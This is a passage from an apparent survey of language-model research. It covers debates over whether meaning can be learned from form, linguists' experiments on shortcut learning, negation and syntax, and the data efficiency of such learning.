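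The most troublesome concession was about unit tests, short pieces of code that programmers write to check other code. A unit test might check that a squaring function returns 9 when given 3. GitHub is full of these tests, so its Java code does contain inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, and that this would amount to partial grounding.

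### Recovering what the text leaves out

Michael thought this reply failed. A model that predicts the next token will sooner or later encounter an unfinished line stating that the square function applied to 3 equals something, and to predict the next token there, it has to work out the square of 3. Nobody needs to tell it that unit tests are special, because they are part of the text it has to predict. Other clues are less obvious. Programmers look up items in a list by position, and in working code the position almost never exceeds the length of the list, so a learner can infer something about the result of the arithmetic used to compute it.

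He also objected more generally to the inference that if meaning is absent from the data, a learner cannot recover it. Statistical models often recover variables that nobody observed. Graham Neubig, a computational linguist, had suggested in the conference chat that a model might learn something from form that has the same structure as meaning, and would then need only a little grounding to connect the two.

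Michael illustrated this with color. Suppose O, while under water, has worked out from the messages where every color word falls on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out) without knowing what any of those words mean. He then swims ashore and asks A to show him something light, something dark, and so on. After half a dozen examples, he can use "lavender" correctly without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael asks where O learned the word and can only answer "partly underwater, and partly on land".

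Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University published a similar experiment in 2022. They gave language models a few examples that tied words to a simple world written out as text, such as a grid in which one position was "left", and tested them on related words, such as "right". They did the same with color names and numerical color codes. The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 learned the words it was shown and extended the scheme to several it had not been shown. The grids and codes were themselves text, so the model never saw an actual color. Still, the result supports Neubig's suggestion that a model can learn much of what it needs from form before it is given examples that connect words to the world.

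Bender agreed in the chat that language has a lot of structure, and that a system with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle learn a lot from it. If so, the dispute is about how large the toehold has to be. Michael suspected it could be quite small, perhaps no more than the general assumptions any learning system starts with. In that case, the claim that form teaches no meaning is mostly wrong, though form still doesn't teach all of it.

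### A formal test on a small language

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the dispute over unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They gave their learner more help than any real text could. It can choose two expressions and a context, and it is always told correctly whether the two have the same value there. From these answers it must assign a representation to each expression. It succeeds if a second program, given only the representations and the context, can always determine whether two expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

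One example is a language that consists of the ten digits, the plus sign, and the numbers and sums written with them. The learner starts with a fixed list of all possible strings, with the empty string at position 0, "0" at position 1, "1" at position 2, and so on. To represent "2+2", it goes down the list and queries whether each string has the same value. The answer is yes for "4", at position 5, so the learner represents "2+2" by the number 5.

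| Expression | First string with the same value | Representation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2+2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1+3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2+3 | 5 | 6 |

Merrill and colleagues describe a method that gives two expressions the same representation exactly when they have the same value. They prove that it works for every language in which an expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs.

But the learner still does not know that "4" is the number of legs on a dog. Suppose each numeral stood for twice its usual value. Then "2+2" and "4" would both stand for 8, and the learner would get the same answer to every question it could ask. It has learned how the expressions relate to one another, but not what they stand for. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists of referring to things in the world, a system without grounding clearly lacks it. They were testing Bender and Koller's further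 claim that such a system could not even emulate understanding.

Emulation can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of short programs, each of which checks whether a number n is less than a number M. Each program states its own n, but all of them share the same M, which the learner never sees and which may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 50, and each check comes out true. M might be infinite, making the check always true, or it might be 51, making the check false from n = 51 onward. The learner has the same answers in both cases, so it produces the same representation, which must be wrong for one of them. More questions do not help, because M could always be one greater than the largest n the learner has tried.

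Merrill and colleagues conclude that ungrounded models face a fundamental limit, but their proof supports Bender and Koller less than that conclusion suggests. A learner that could run the programs would fail too, because it would only see them print "true" or "false" for one n after another, which is the same information it had before. The proof therefore does not separate learners who have access to the world from learners who lack it. The result also depends on letting n grow without limit and on forbidding any error. If n can go no higher than a million, the learner can find what it needs to know about M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues note this effect themselves, and say that they prove nothing about natural languages. They expect English to be harder than code, since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on surroundings the text never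 records.

An appendix to their paper deals with a problem closer to real training data, since web text comes from many people with different beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks two statements are both false. In one case Ben agrees with her, and in another he thinks the second statement is true. If the learner can find out only whether somebody treats the two statements as equivalent, the answer is yes in both cases because Ann does, so even unlimited questions will not tell the learner which case it is in.

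Michael had raised a similar difficulty without the mathematics. A model can often supply facts, but it might equally have stored claims common in encyclopedias, widely held beliefs, or what American schools teach. These categories overlap heavily but are not identical, and the training objective does not single out the true claims, so the user has to supply the notion of a fact. Michael considered this the lasting part of Bender and Koller's case. Although he called his essay a "takedown" in the Quanta interview, its last third defends them on this point and on the claim that a learner that only watches may never separate causes from correlations, and may then generalize badly when circumstances change.

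### Othello and a robot on a grid

Experiments on small models have since tested whether a network trained to predict symbols also learns what they represent. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a Transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello, using transcripts that listed only the squares where players had placed their discs. They gave the model neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li's group then trained another model after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply memorized games.

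To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes, small separate networks that use the model's internal activity to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a model with random parameters. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so they also altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a changed board, then checked whether the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that even very simple probes worked if they were trained to identify which discs belonged to the player about to move, instead of which were black.

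An Othello board, much like a file system, could count as an abstract world outside the signal under Bender and Koller's definitions. The transcripts contain only the moves, but the model reconstructed the board well enough to use it. This is strong evidence against the general principle that a learner cannot recover what its data leaves out, and against the intuition that a model trained on prediction learns only which symbols tend to occur together.

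The experiment does not refute the whole argument. Li's group needed labeled boards to train the probes, so they themselves supplied the link between the model's activity and actual squares. Bender and Koller say that link is missing. The random games also expressed no intent, because nobody was trying to win. And no amount of English text fully determines the world in the way a list of Othello moves determines the board.

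Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT came closer to the Java test. In a paper published in 2023 and revised in 2024, they trained a 350-million-parameter model on programs that steer a robot around a small grid. Before each program, the training text gave several examples of the grid before and after the robot had moved. By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new examples. As training progressed, probes also got better at reading from the model's activity where the robot would be after each command, although the training text never showed these intermediate states.

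To check that the probes weren't working out the states by themselves, Jin and Rinard redefined the commands and trained new probes to find the states that the new definitions would produce. The model had never learned those definitions, and the new probes did worse. This suggests that the model itself had represented what the original commands do.

The before-and-after grids are examples of inputs and outputs. The Java test forbids such examples, but Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests allows them, so the experiment does not contradict their argument. It does show that the concession is a large one, because a modest number of inputs and outputs, written as ordinary text, was enough for the model to learn how the commands operate step by step.

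### Whether meaning needs reference

Other critics rejected the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that the octopus test assumes that meaning is determined by reference, the link between a word and what it stands for. Philosophers have long used examples to show that the two differ. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but differ in meaning, and "unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns. Piantadosi and Hill prefer conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. On this theory, understanding "prime number" means knowing how it relates to concepts such as division and whole numbers, and text is full of such relations.

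Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model's architecture, training data and training objective don't show whether it has meanings. They say researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, as the Othello experiments did. This contradicts Bender and Koller's claim to have an a priori argument that form alone cannot teach meaning.

Conceptual role has its own weakness. The doubled numerals above stand in all the same relations as the ordinary ones but have different values. Relations alone therefore seem to leave open what a set of concepts is about, unless something else fixes what a few of them refer to. This is a problem for "coconut" but hardly matters for "prime number".

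In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that reference matters but argue that language models may have it. Linzen's experiments had cast doubt on the competence claim, so a skeptic about one claim was not necessarily a skeptic about the others. The paper builds on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. For example, a woman called Lucy might have only one belief about the mathematician Peano, and it might be false. She would still refer to him when she said "Peano", because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. The text that language models learn from also has a history of use by people who were in contact with the world, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer.

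On this account O refers to bears when he sends the word "bear", even though he could not pick one out. This is a good reply to the claim that reference requires seeing the thing in question. It is a weaker reply to the claim about understanding, because people can refer to things they barely understand. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", despite knowing little about them.

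*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts the reply's externalism but argues that a speaker's intentions still play a part in reference. Lucy may know nothing true about Peano and still intend to refer to the man others call by that name. If words need such an intention to have meaning, a history of use is not enough, and a model with no intentions produces meaningless words.

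This shifts the dispute from whether a model can understand what others say to whether it means anything by what it says. In 2020 Bender and Koller defined understanding as recovering somebody else's intent, which a system might conceivably do without any intent of its own. What philosophers call speaker meaning requires such an intent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes it from linguistic meaning, the standing meaning of the words themselves. A model could therefore interpret A's message about the bear correctly and still mean nothing by its reply. Evidence about what models can interpret is relevant to Bender and Koller's definition, but it does not settle whether models mean anything by what they produce.

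### Where the argument stands

Soon after the paper, Bender began to put more emphasis on the speaker. In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* (2021), she told an audience of doctoral students that artificial agents have at best a limited capacity for communicative intent, that some language systems have none, and that people are remarkably quick to imagine a mind behind any text they read. She raised the same concern throughout "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on the risks of large models that she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others that year. Her slides for the University of Washington's *Neural language models* class show that she was still teaching the octopus and the Java test in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The slides add that the Java model has "no understanding of what unit tests mean". This avoids Michael's objection by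 assuming what he disputed, that a model could not learn from the code what unit tests mean.

Other researchers have mostly treated the question as open. Christopher Potts and colleagues, in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), concluded that skepticism about future models "may be premature". They knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language, but thought it far from obvious that the models would. Michael Guerzhoy published teaching materials on the dispute in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), because many students knew the argument but had probably never examined it critically. In one discussion question, he asks where the claim that arithmetic cannot be learned from form might have gone wrong.

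*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents conceptual role and inherited reference as viable replies, and notes that a 2022 survey found NLP researchers about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. It adds a third reply from Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that researchers should examine models' internal representations for the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone.

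## What linguists' experiments said about data and generalization

Bender and Koller's argument did not require measuring any model's performance, but other critics ran experiments. They wrote test sentences for which a shortcut and a correct analysis give different answers, and found that BERT often gave the shortcut's answer. Some also measured how quickly models' grammar improved with more text, and estimated that human-like accuracy would take an unrealistic amount of text.

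### Word overlap in place of inference

In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, a system must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The training set has 392,702 sentence pairs. BERT fine-tuned on them classified 84% of the test pairs correctly.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that a system could get many of these pairs right by answering "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. In the MNLI training set, 2,158 pairs fit this shortcut and only 261 contradict it. They therefore built HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and each shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of the pairs that test it.

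| Shortcut: answer "implies" if the second sentence is | Pair on which the shortcut fails | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| made up of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
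| a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50% in every cell. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT got every pair wrong.

Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues dropped about half of them for failing simple control questions. The remaining crowdworkers were about equally accurate on pairs where the shortcuts worked (75%) and pairs where the shortcuts failed (77%), so the shortcuts do not explain their mistakes. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

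McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to MNLI. BERT had done well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object, so it probably had the information, but training on MNLI did too little to make it use that information. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. It might have just learned the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT then correctly rejected 93% of pairs such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", up from 1%, without having trained on that template. It scored zero on the passive sentences they had left out.

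HANS is therefore good evidence that BERT's high MNLI score did not mean it had learned to draw inferences from sentence structure. It is weaker evidence about the limits of language models, because a modest amount of the right training data fixed most of the problem, and McCoy and colleagues tested only the smaller version of BERT, with 110 million parameters.

### The word "not" in an argument test

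*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined BERT's surprisingly high score on a test of argument comprehension. In each item, the system reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two further statements connects them. One item claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. The options are "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which supports the argument, and "All other search engines redirect to Google", which defeats it. BERT's best run scored 77%, compared with about 80% for untrained people. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT was following the arguments, because nobody had supplied it with the facts about search engines and monopolies that this item requires.

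Niven and Kao found that the correct statement contained "not" more often than the wrong one. The word appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of items, and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. Other common words gave similar clues. When they removed the claim and the reason, so that there was no argument left to complete, BERT's best run still scored 71%.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated. For example, when the claim is changed to say that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other statement becomes the right answer. Each pair of statements now appeared once with each answer, so no word in them could reveal which was right. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its median to 50%, which is chance. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

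This result holds for BERT trained on this dataset. The training set had only 1,210 items, and in 5 of 20 runs BERT failed to learn even those, so the experiment cannot show what a language model would learn from more or better examples. It does show that a near-human score can mean little. Niven and Kao added that the problem would get worse as models improved, because BERT had picked up subtler clues than the simpler systems they tested.

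### Negation

The experiments on negation tested pretrained models without fine-tuning, so a flawed fine-tuning dataset could not have caused the failures. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took her sentences from studies of human language processing. In one example, BERT had to predict the last word of "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", and she compared the probabilities it gave to "bird" and "tree". BERT did very well on the affirmative sentences, but Ettinger reported that it completely failed to show any general understanding of negation.

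People also have some trouble with these sentences. In the 1983 study that supplied them, people's brain responses about 400 milliseconds after a word indicated that they found "bird" a better fit, even after "not". Given time to think, people know that "A robin is not a bird" is false, and Ettinger held BERT to that standard.

Her negation set had only 88 sentences. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, produced 42,867 negated sentences by inserting words such as "not" into fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. The larger BERT's top answer was "fly" for both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...", with a slightly higher probability for the second. On the largest group of questions, BERT's top answer stayed the same after negation in 45% of cases on average. Adding a word before the question also easily changed BERT's answer. It completed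 "Talk? Birds can ..." with "talk".

A model's errors with negation are partly excusable because it is trained to predict text. People seldom write sentences like "A robin is not a tree", and as Julian Michael pointed out about GPT-2, the most probable continuation need not be true. Kassner and Schütze suspected that the rarity of negated sentences was part of the explanation, and tested this by training a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. If the text said somebody was good, the model should have inferred that the same person was not bad. It reproduced 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only 20% of the new ones right. After fine-tuning on sentences labeled true or false, it classified all the new ones correctly.

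BERT could learn negation from labels but did not learn it from prediction, even when negative sentences were common. New architectures seemed necessary to Kassner and Schütze. But they used a small artificial vocabulary and only one model size, so they did not test whether prediction at a much larger scale would be enough. Larger models later did far better on similar tests.

### How much text would grammar take?

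In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) asked whether larger networks and more text could remove models' grammatical errors, or whether better architectures would be needed. They cited Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" in a footnote to the first possibility.

Linguists tested whether language models had learned agreement between subject and verb. A model that has learned English grammar should give "The author laughs" a higher probability than "The author laugh". The test is harder when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The author next to the guards has books", because a model that relies on the nearest noun will give "have" a higher probability than "has".

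They trained 125 LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time. They used five network sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units in each of two layers, and five amounts of Wikipedia text, from 2 million to 80 million words. For each combination of size and amount, they trained five networks on different stretches of text.

With 10 million words or more, the models were over 99% accurate when the verb stood next to its subject. Harder sentences improved slowly or not at all:

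- Networks with 400 units per layer did better than smaller ones, but going beyond 400 made no difference.
- Accuracy rose between 2 and 10 million words and again between 20 and 40 million. It did not clearly rise between 10 and 20 million, or between 40 and 80 million.
- In "The movies the security guard has are good", which leaves out the word "that", accuracy leveled off at around 70%.
- In "The authors laugh and have books", accuracy did not improve between 10 and 80 million words. The models did better on the longer "The authors know many different languages and have books", which suggests that they had not learned a general rule about verbs joined by "and".

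To estimate how much text would bring the remaining constructions up to human accuracy, van Schijndel and colleagues assumed that every doubling of the text removes the same percentage of the errors. If E₀ is the error rate at D₀ words and r is the fraction of errors left after one doubling, the error rate at D words is:

E(D) = E₀ × r^(log₂(D/D₀))

This is the same kind of power law that Hestness and colleagues had found for other tasks. Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of sentences after 40 million words, and people make errors on 5%. If each doubling of the data removes a tenth of the errors, the model needs about 13 doublings, or about 370 billion words, to match people. If each doubling removes a fifth, it needs about 6 doublings, or 3 billion words. A small change in the measured rate thus changes the amount of data needed more than a hundredfold.

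Van Schijndel and colleagues based their estimates on the rate of improvement between 20 and 40 million words, the step with the largest gains after the first. They called the estimates conservative and concluded that every remaining construction would take more than 10 billion tokens. Estimates based on other steps, given in an appendix, often differ enormously from these.

| Sentence type | Example | Tokens needed, from the 20–40 million step | Tokens needed, from the 40–80 million step |
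| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long phrases joined by "and" | The authors know many different languages and have/has books | 1 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Verb after a clause with "that" | The movie that the guards like has/have drama | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Verb inside a clause without "that" | The movies the security guard has/have are good | 8 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Pronoun after a clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself/themselves | 6 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10²³ |
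| Short phrases joined by "and" | The authors laugh and have/has books | 9 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10²² |

For long phrases joined by "and", the two estimates differ by a factor of two million. For four of the eight constructions, errors increased between 10 and 20 million words, so that step gives no estimate. The data are therefore too noisy to support a forecast, but they support the finding that accuracy improved slowly and unevenly up to 80 million words.

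The conclusion that these amounts were unrealistic was soon outdated. T5's training text, described a month later, had about 130 billion words, exceeding three of the eight estimates from the 20–40 million step. In 2023 Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, exceeding six of the eight. Van Schijndel and colleagues were partly concerned with how much text people need, and they could still say that no child hears that much.

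The extrapolation also applied only to LSTMs. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict tokens late in a passage worse than Transformers do, which matters when a sentence's subject and verb are far apart. Van Schijndel and colleagues had anticipated this objection by comparing their models with two Transformers, BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. These had trained on 3.3 billion and 1 billion words respectively, but did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten conditions, and sometimes did worse.

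Van Schijndel and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was rough. They had taken the Transformer scores from another researcher, who used different verbs and a different scoring method. BERT's input also included only the words before the verb, although it had trained with words on both sides. Yoav Goldberg, another computational linguist, had reported much better results when BERT received the whole sentence.

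### Architecture against data

In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison with 34 sets of test sentences. Some measured a word's surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns the word a lower probability. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". They have less trouble when "forgotten" replaces "kicked". If a model has human-like grammar, the surprisal of "found" should be lower after "forgotten" than after "kicked". It should also be lower after "who was kicked" than after "kicked" alone, and replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" should make less difference when "who was" is present.

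Hu and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of news text. Architecture affected the scores more than the amount of text did. One network, which was trained on sentences and diagrams of their grammatical structure, matched a purely sequential network trained on about 100 times as much text.

Their results also showed that a model with a lower loss does not always have better grammar than a model of a different design. On the largest training set, the network that had seen the diagrams predicted words less well than the LSTM, with a perplexity of about 70 compared with 57, but it did better on the grammar tests. Lowering the loss of a single design could still improve its grammar.

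The GPT-2 results complicate the case for architecture. Versions that Hu and colleagues trained on 14 and 42 million tokens scored about as well as one of OpenAI's own GPT-2 models, which was trained on over 100 times as much text. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign of diminishing returns from data. But their versions used GPT-2's original vocabulary of word fragments, which OpenAI had derived from its much larger collection of text. When Hu and colleagues used whole words instead, the grammar scores dropped sharply. The largest version of GPT-2 had the highest average score, and both it and OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 outperformed all the other models on every group of tests.

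### Linzen's case against the leaderboards

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, a paper presented at ACL in July 2020, Tal Linzen connected the shortcut studies with the work on data. He argued that benchmarks such as GLUE rewarded the wrong thing if the goal was a system that learns language as people do.

Linzen's first complaint was that leaderboards didn't account for how much text a model had trained on. By his estimates, the training text grew from 3.3 billion words for BERT in October 2018 to 13 billion for Google's XLNet and 28 billion for Facebook's RoBERTa in mid-2019, and to 130 billion for T5 that October. A person hears fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, so T5 trained on at least 1,300 times as much. Linzen attributed T5's lead over BERT on SuperGLUE mainly to scale, since the two designs were similar. Such leaderboards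 put a system that learns a great deal from 50 million words at a disadvantage, and researchers may give up on its design before finding out what it could do.

His other complaint was that benchmarks split a single dataset at random into training and test items. Any quirk in how crowdworkers wrote the items then appears in both sets. For instance, when workers had to write a sentence that contradicted another, many just inserted "not". A system that links "not" with contradiction will do well on the test, but will wrongly judge that "The man is awake" and "The man is not sleeping" contradict each other.

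Linzen proposed a "Generalization Leaderboard" to run alongside the existing ones. All models would train on the same text, some versions of which would have fewer than 100 million words, and researchers would train and test them separately in several languages. Experts would write the test items to follow the rules of the language, and nobody could fine-tune a model on the benchmark. Models would get credit for learning a task from very few examples, and the leaderboard would break scores down by grammatical phenomenon.

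He also answered the objection that children learn from seeing and doing as well as from hearing words. He doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion, and he proposed testing this with models that learn from both images and text.

Linzen granted that the models had "considerable value in applications". A company with billions of web pages has no reason to limit a model to what a child hears, and a translation system can be useful even if it didn't learn the way a human translator does. Linzen's argument gave scientists a reason not to treat the results as an explanation of how people learn, but it gave developers little reason to stop scaling, at least for English. Data efficiency does matter commercially for languages with little written text.

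GPT-3 appeared between Linzen's paper and the meeting. It could perform tasks from a few examples, as he had asked of models, but it was trained on even more text than T5.

### The generative linguists' position

Many linguists believed that no learner could acquire a language from realistic input without strong assumptions about what languages are like. This idea is central to generative linguistics, the tradition that began with Noam Chomsky. In a standard example, a child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that English forms questions by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. Both rules fit these sentences, but they produce different questions from "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make that mistake, although they may hear few sentences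 that rule it out. Chomsky inferred that people are born with a bias toward rules based on sentence structure.

In March 2019, a month after GPT-2 appeared, the journal *Language* published a debate about how linguists in this tradition should view neural networks. Joe Pater, a linguist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, traced generative linguistics and neural network research to 1957, when Chomsky and Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of an early neural network, published founding works. Pater argued that the separation between the two fields was holding both back. Linguists had detailed theories of structure but needed better accounts of learning, and he thought they were unlikely to find them without neural and statistical methods.

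Iris Berent and Gary Marcus replied that Pater had played down a basic disagreement. In generative linguistics, the mind represents a phrase as a unit with parts, and its rules apply to any unit of the right kind. The rule that makes "the author next to the guards" singular also works with a newly invented noun. Berent and Marcus argued that most neural networks have no such structured representations and therefore cannot generalize as freely as people do. In their view, either those networks were correct and linguistics needed radical revision, or other models had to replace them.

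Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz based their reply on learning theory. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so a learner can generalize only if it favors some rules over others, and preferences that help it learn one kind of pattern will make it worse at learning another. On this view, every neural network has built-in assumptions, though they are harder to see than those of a written grammar. Rawski and Heinz argued that linguists should work out what those assumptions are.

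These replies have different consequences for scale. If Berent and Marcus are right, more text will not help much, because the network lacks the kind of representation it needs. Rawski and Heinz's point allows for a network that has or acquires suitable preferences. McCoy, Robert Frank and Linzen found that, on the question-forming problem, networks built to process sentences as trees favored the structural rule, while ordinary sequential networks did not. But the networks were trained only on examples of this task, and pretraining might have changed which rule they favored.

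### Preferences that appear with more text

In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Alex Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues at New York University distinguished between detecting a grammatical feature and relying on it when generalizing. BERT's failures on HANS suggested that a model could detect a feature without relying on it. The group found that pretraining on enough text could change which features a model preferred.

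Their test set has 20 tasks in which a grammatical rule and a superficial one both fit the fine-tuning examples. In one task, the model learns to separate sentences that have both a main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the" from sentences that have neither. It then sorts sentences that have only one of these features, such as an "-ing" main verb but no "the", so that researchers can tell which rule it adopted.

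The team trained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a model closely based on BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with a version that Facebook had trained on about 30 billion words. Most of the models could detect both kinds of feature when a task required it. But when both rules fit, all twelve of the team's models mostly followed the superficial one. Only Facebook's model favored the grammatical rule with some regularity, and it still often followed the superficial one.

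Warstadt and colleagues also mixed in a few training examples that only the grammatical rule could explain. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these examples.

| Words of pretraining | Share of clarifying examples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
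| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

This weakens the earlier evidence against scale, because van Schijndel and colleagues had stopped at 80 million words and Hu and colleagues' controlled comparison at 42 million tokens, far below the point where the preference for grammatical rules appeared. The comparison with Facebook's model is imperfect, since it also trained on news and web pages that the others had not seen, but the steady change among the smaller models supports the same conclusion.

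The experiment supports Linzen too, since a child does not need 30 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that more text would probably continue to improve models, but that better methods might teach models much sooner which features to use, since models detect the useful ones early. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* Models needed only about 10 million to 100 million words to represent most of the grammatical and semantic features tested, but far more to gain the common sense and other skills that typical language tasks require.

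### Training on a child's worth of text

Linzen's proposal to limit training text became a regular competition in 2023. Warstadt, Aaron Mueller and others launched the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version, much of it transcribed speech. The first year's scoring included the test set of ambiguous tasks from Warstadt and colleagues' 2020 experiment.

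The organizers received more than 30 submissions. On the organizers' tests, the winning models, which used a modified version of BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting simpler text first, which mostly did not help. Better design and training therefore let networks learn grammar much better than van Schijndel and colleagues' LSTMs had, from an amount of text those researchers had thought too small for standard networks.

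The second BabyLM round, in 2024, included a track for models that learn from images as well as text, which was the experiment Linzen had proposed on grounding. No submission to that track beat the organizers' baselines. Captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings, so this result does not show that seeing is useless to children. But nobody has yet shown that adding images closes the gap in data efficiency. The organizers also found that teams that used more computation tended to score higher, even though every team had the same limit on text. The text may contain no more words than a child hears, but the models usually read it many times.

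### Impossible languages

Chomsky also objected to language models as science, on the different ground that they can learn just as easily from real languages as from ones no human could acquire, and so can't explain why human languages are the way they are. In 2020 Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers reported evidence for his claim about learning. They found that LSTMs learned number agreement in sentence structures that no natural language has.

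Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim on Transformers in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered the BabyLM text to create artificial languages and trained small versions of GPT-2 on each one. Some languages scrambled or reversed the words of every sentence. Others had a rule that depended on counting. In one, the "s" of "cleans" became a separate marker four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible languages and had the most trouble with random scrambling. The difference was smaller for the counting rules, which the models did learn.

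Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the counting experiment did not test Chomsky's argument. Kallini and colleagues had compared a rule that places a marker four words after the verb with one that places it right next to the verb, and neither refers to phrases. A better test would compare the counting rule with one that places the marker after a whole phrase, however long, since human languages have rules of that kind.

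Experiments on more languages produced less favorable results. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 could mostly tell a real language from altered versions of it, but did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. That October, Imry Ziv and colleagues, including the linguist Roni Katzir, reported that in most comparisons GPT-2 learned the real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. The evidence so far suggests that Transformers have some humanlike preferences, such as keeping related words close together, but it does not show that they share the bias toward sentence structure that generative linguists attribute to people.

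In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's coauthors, rejected both the claim that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the claim that the models make linguistic theory unnecessary. They argued that the models are working examples of a learner that acquires grammar gradually from use, without a grammar built in. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted the essay as a target article, a format that invites other researchers to publish responses.

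Critics can accept that the models write grammatical English. In a 2023 reply to Steven Piantadosi, who had claimed that language models refute Chomsky's approach, Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Heinz argued that the central mystery is how children learn so much from so little, and that models trained on vastly more text do little to solve it. The BabyLM results show, though, that a network with no built-in grammar can learn a good deal of English syntax from about as many words as a child hears, which counts against the strongest claims about what must be innate. Ziv and colleagues' results are still a reason to doubt that children learn it in anything like the same way.

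## Marcus and LeCun on prediction without a world model

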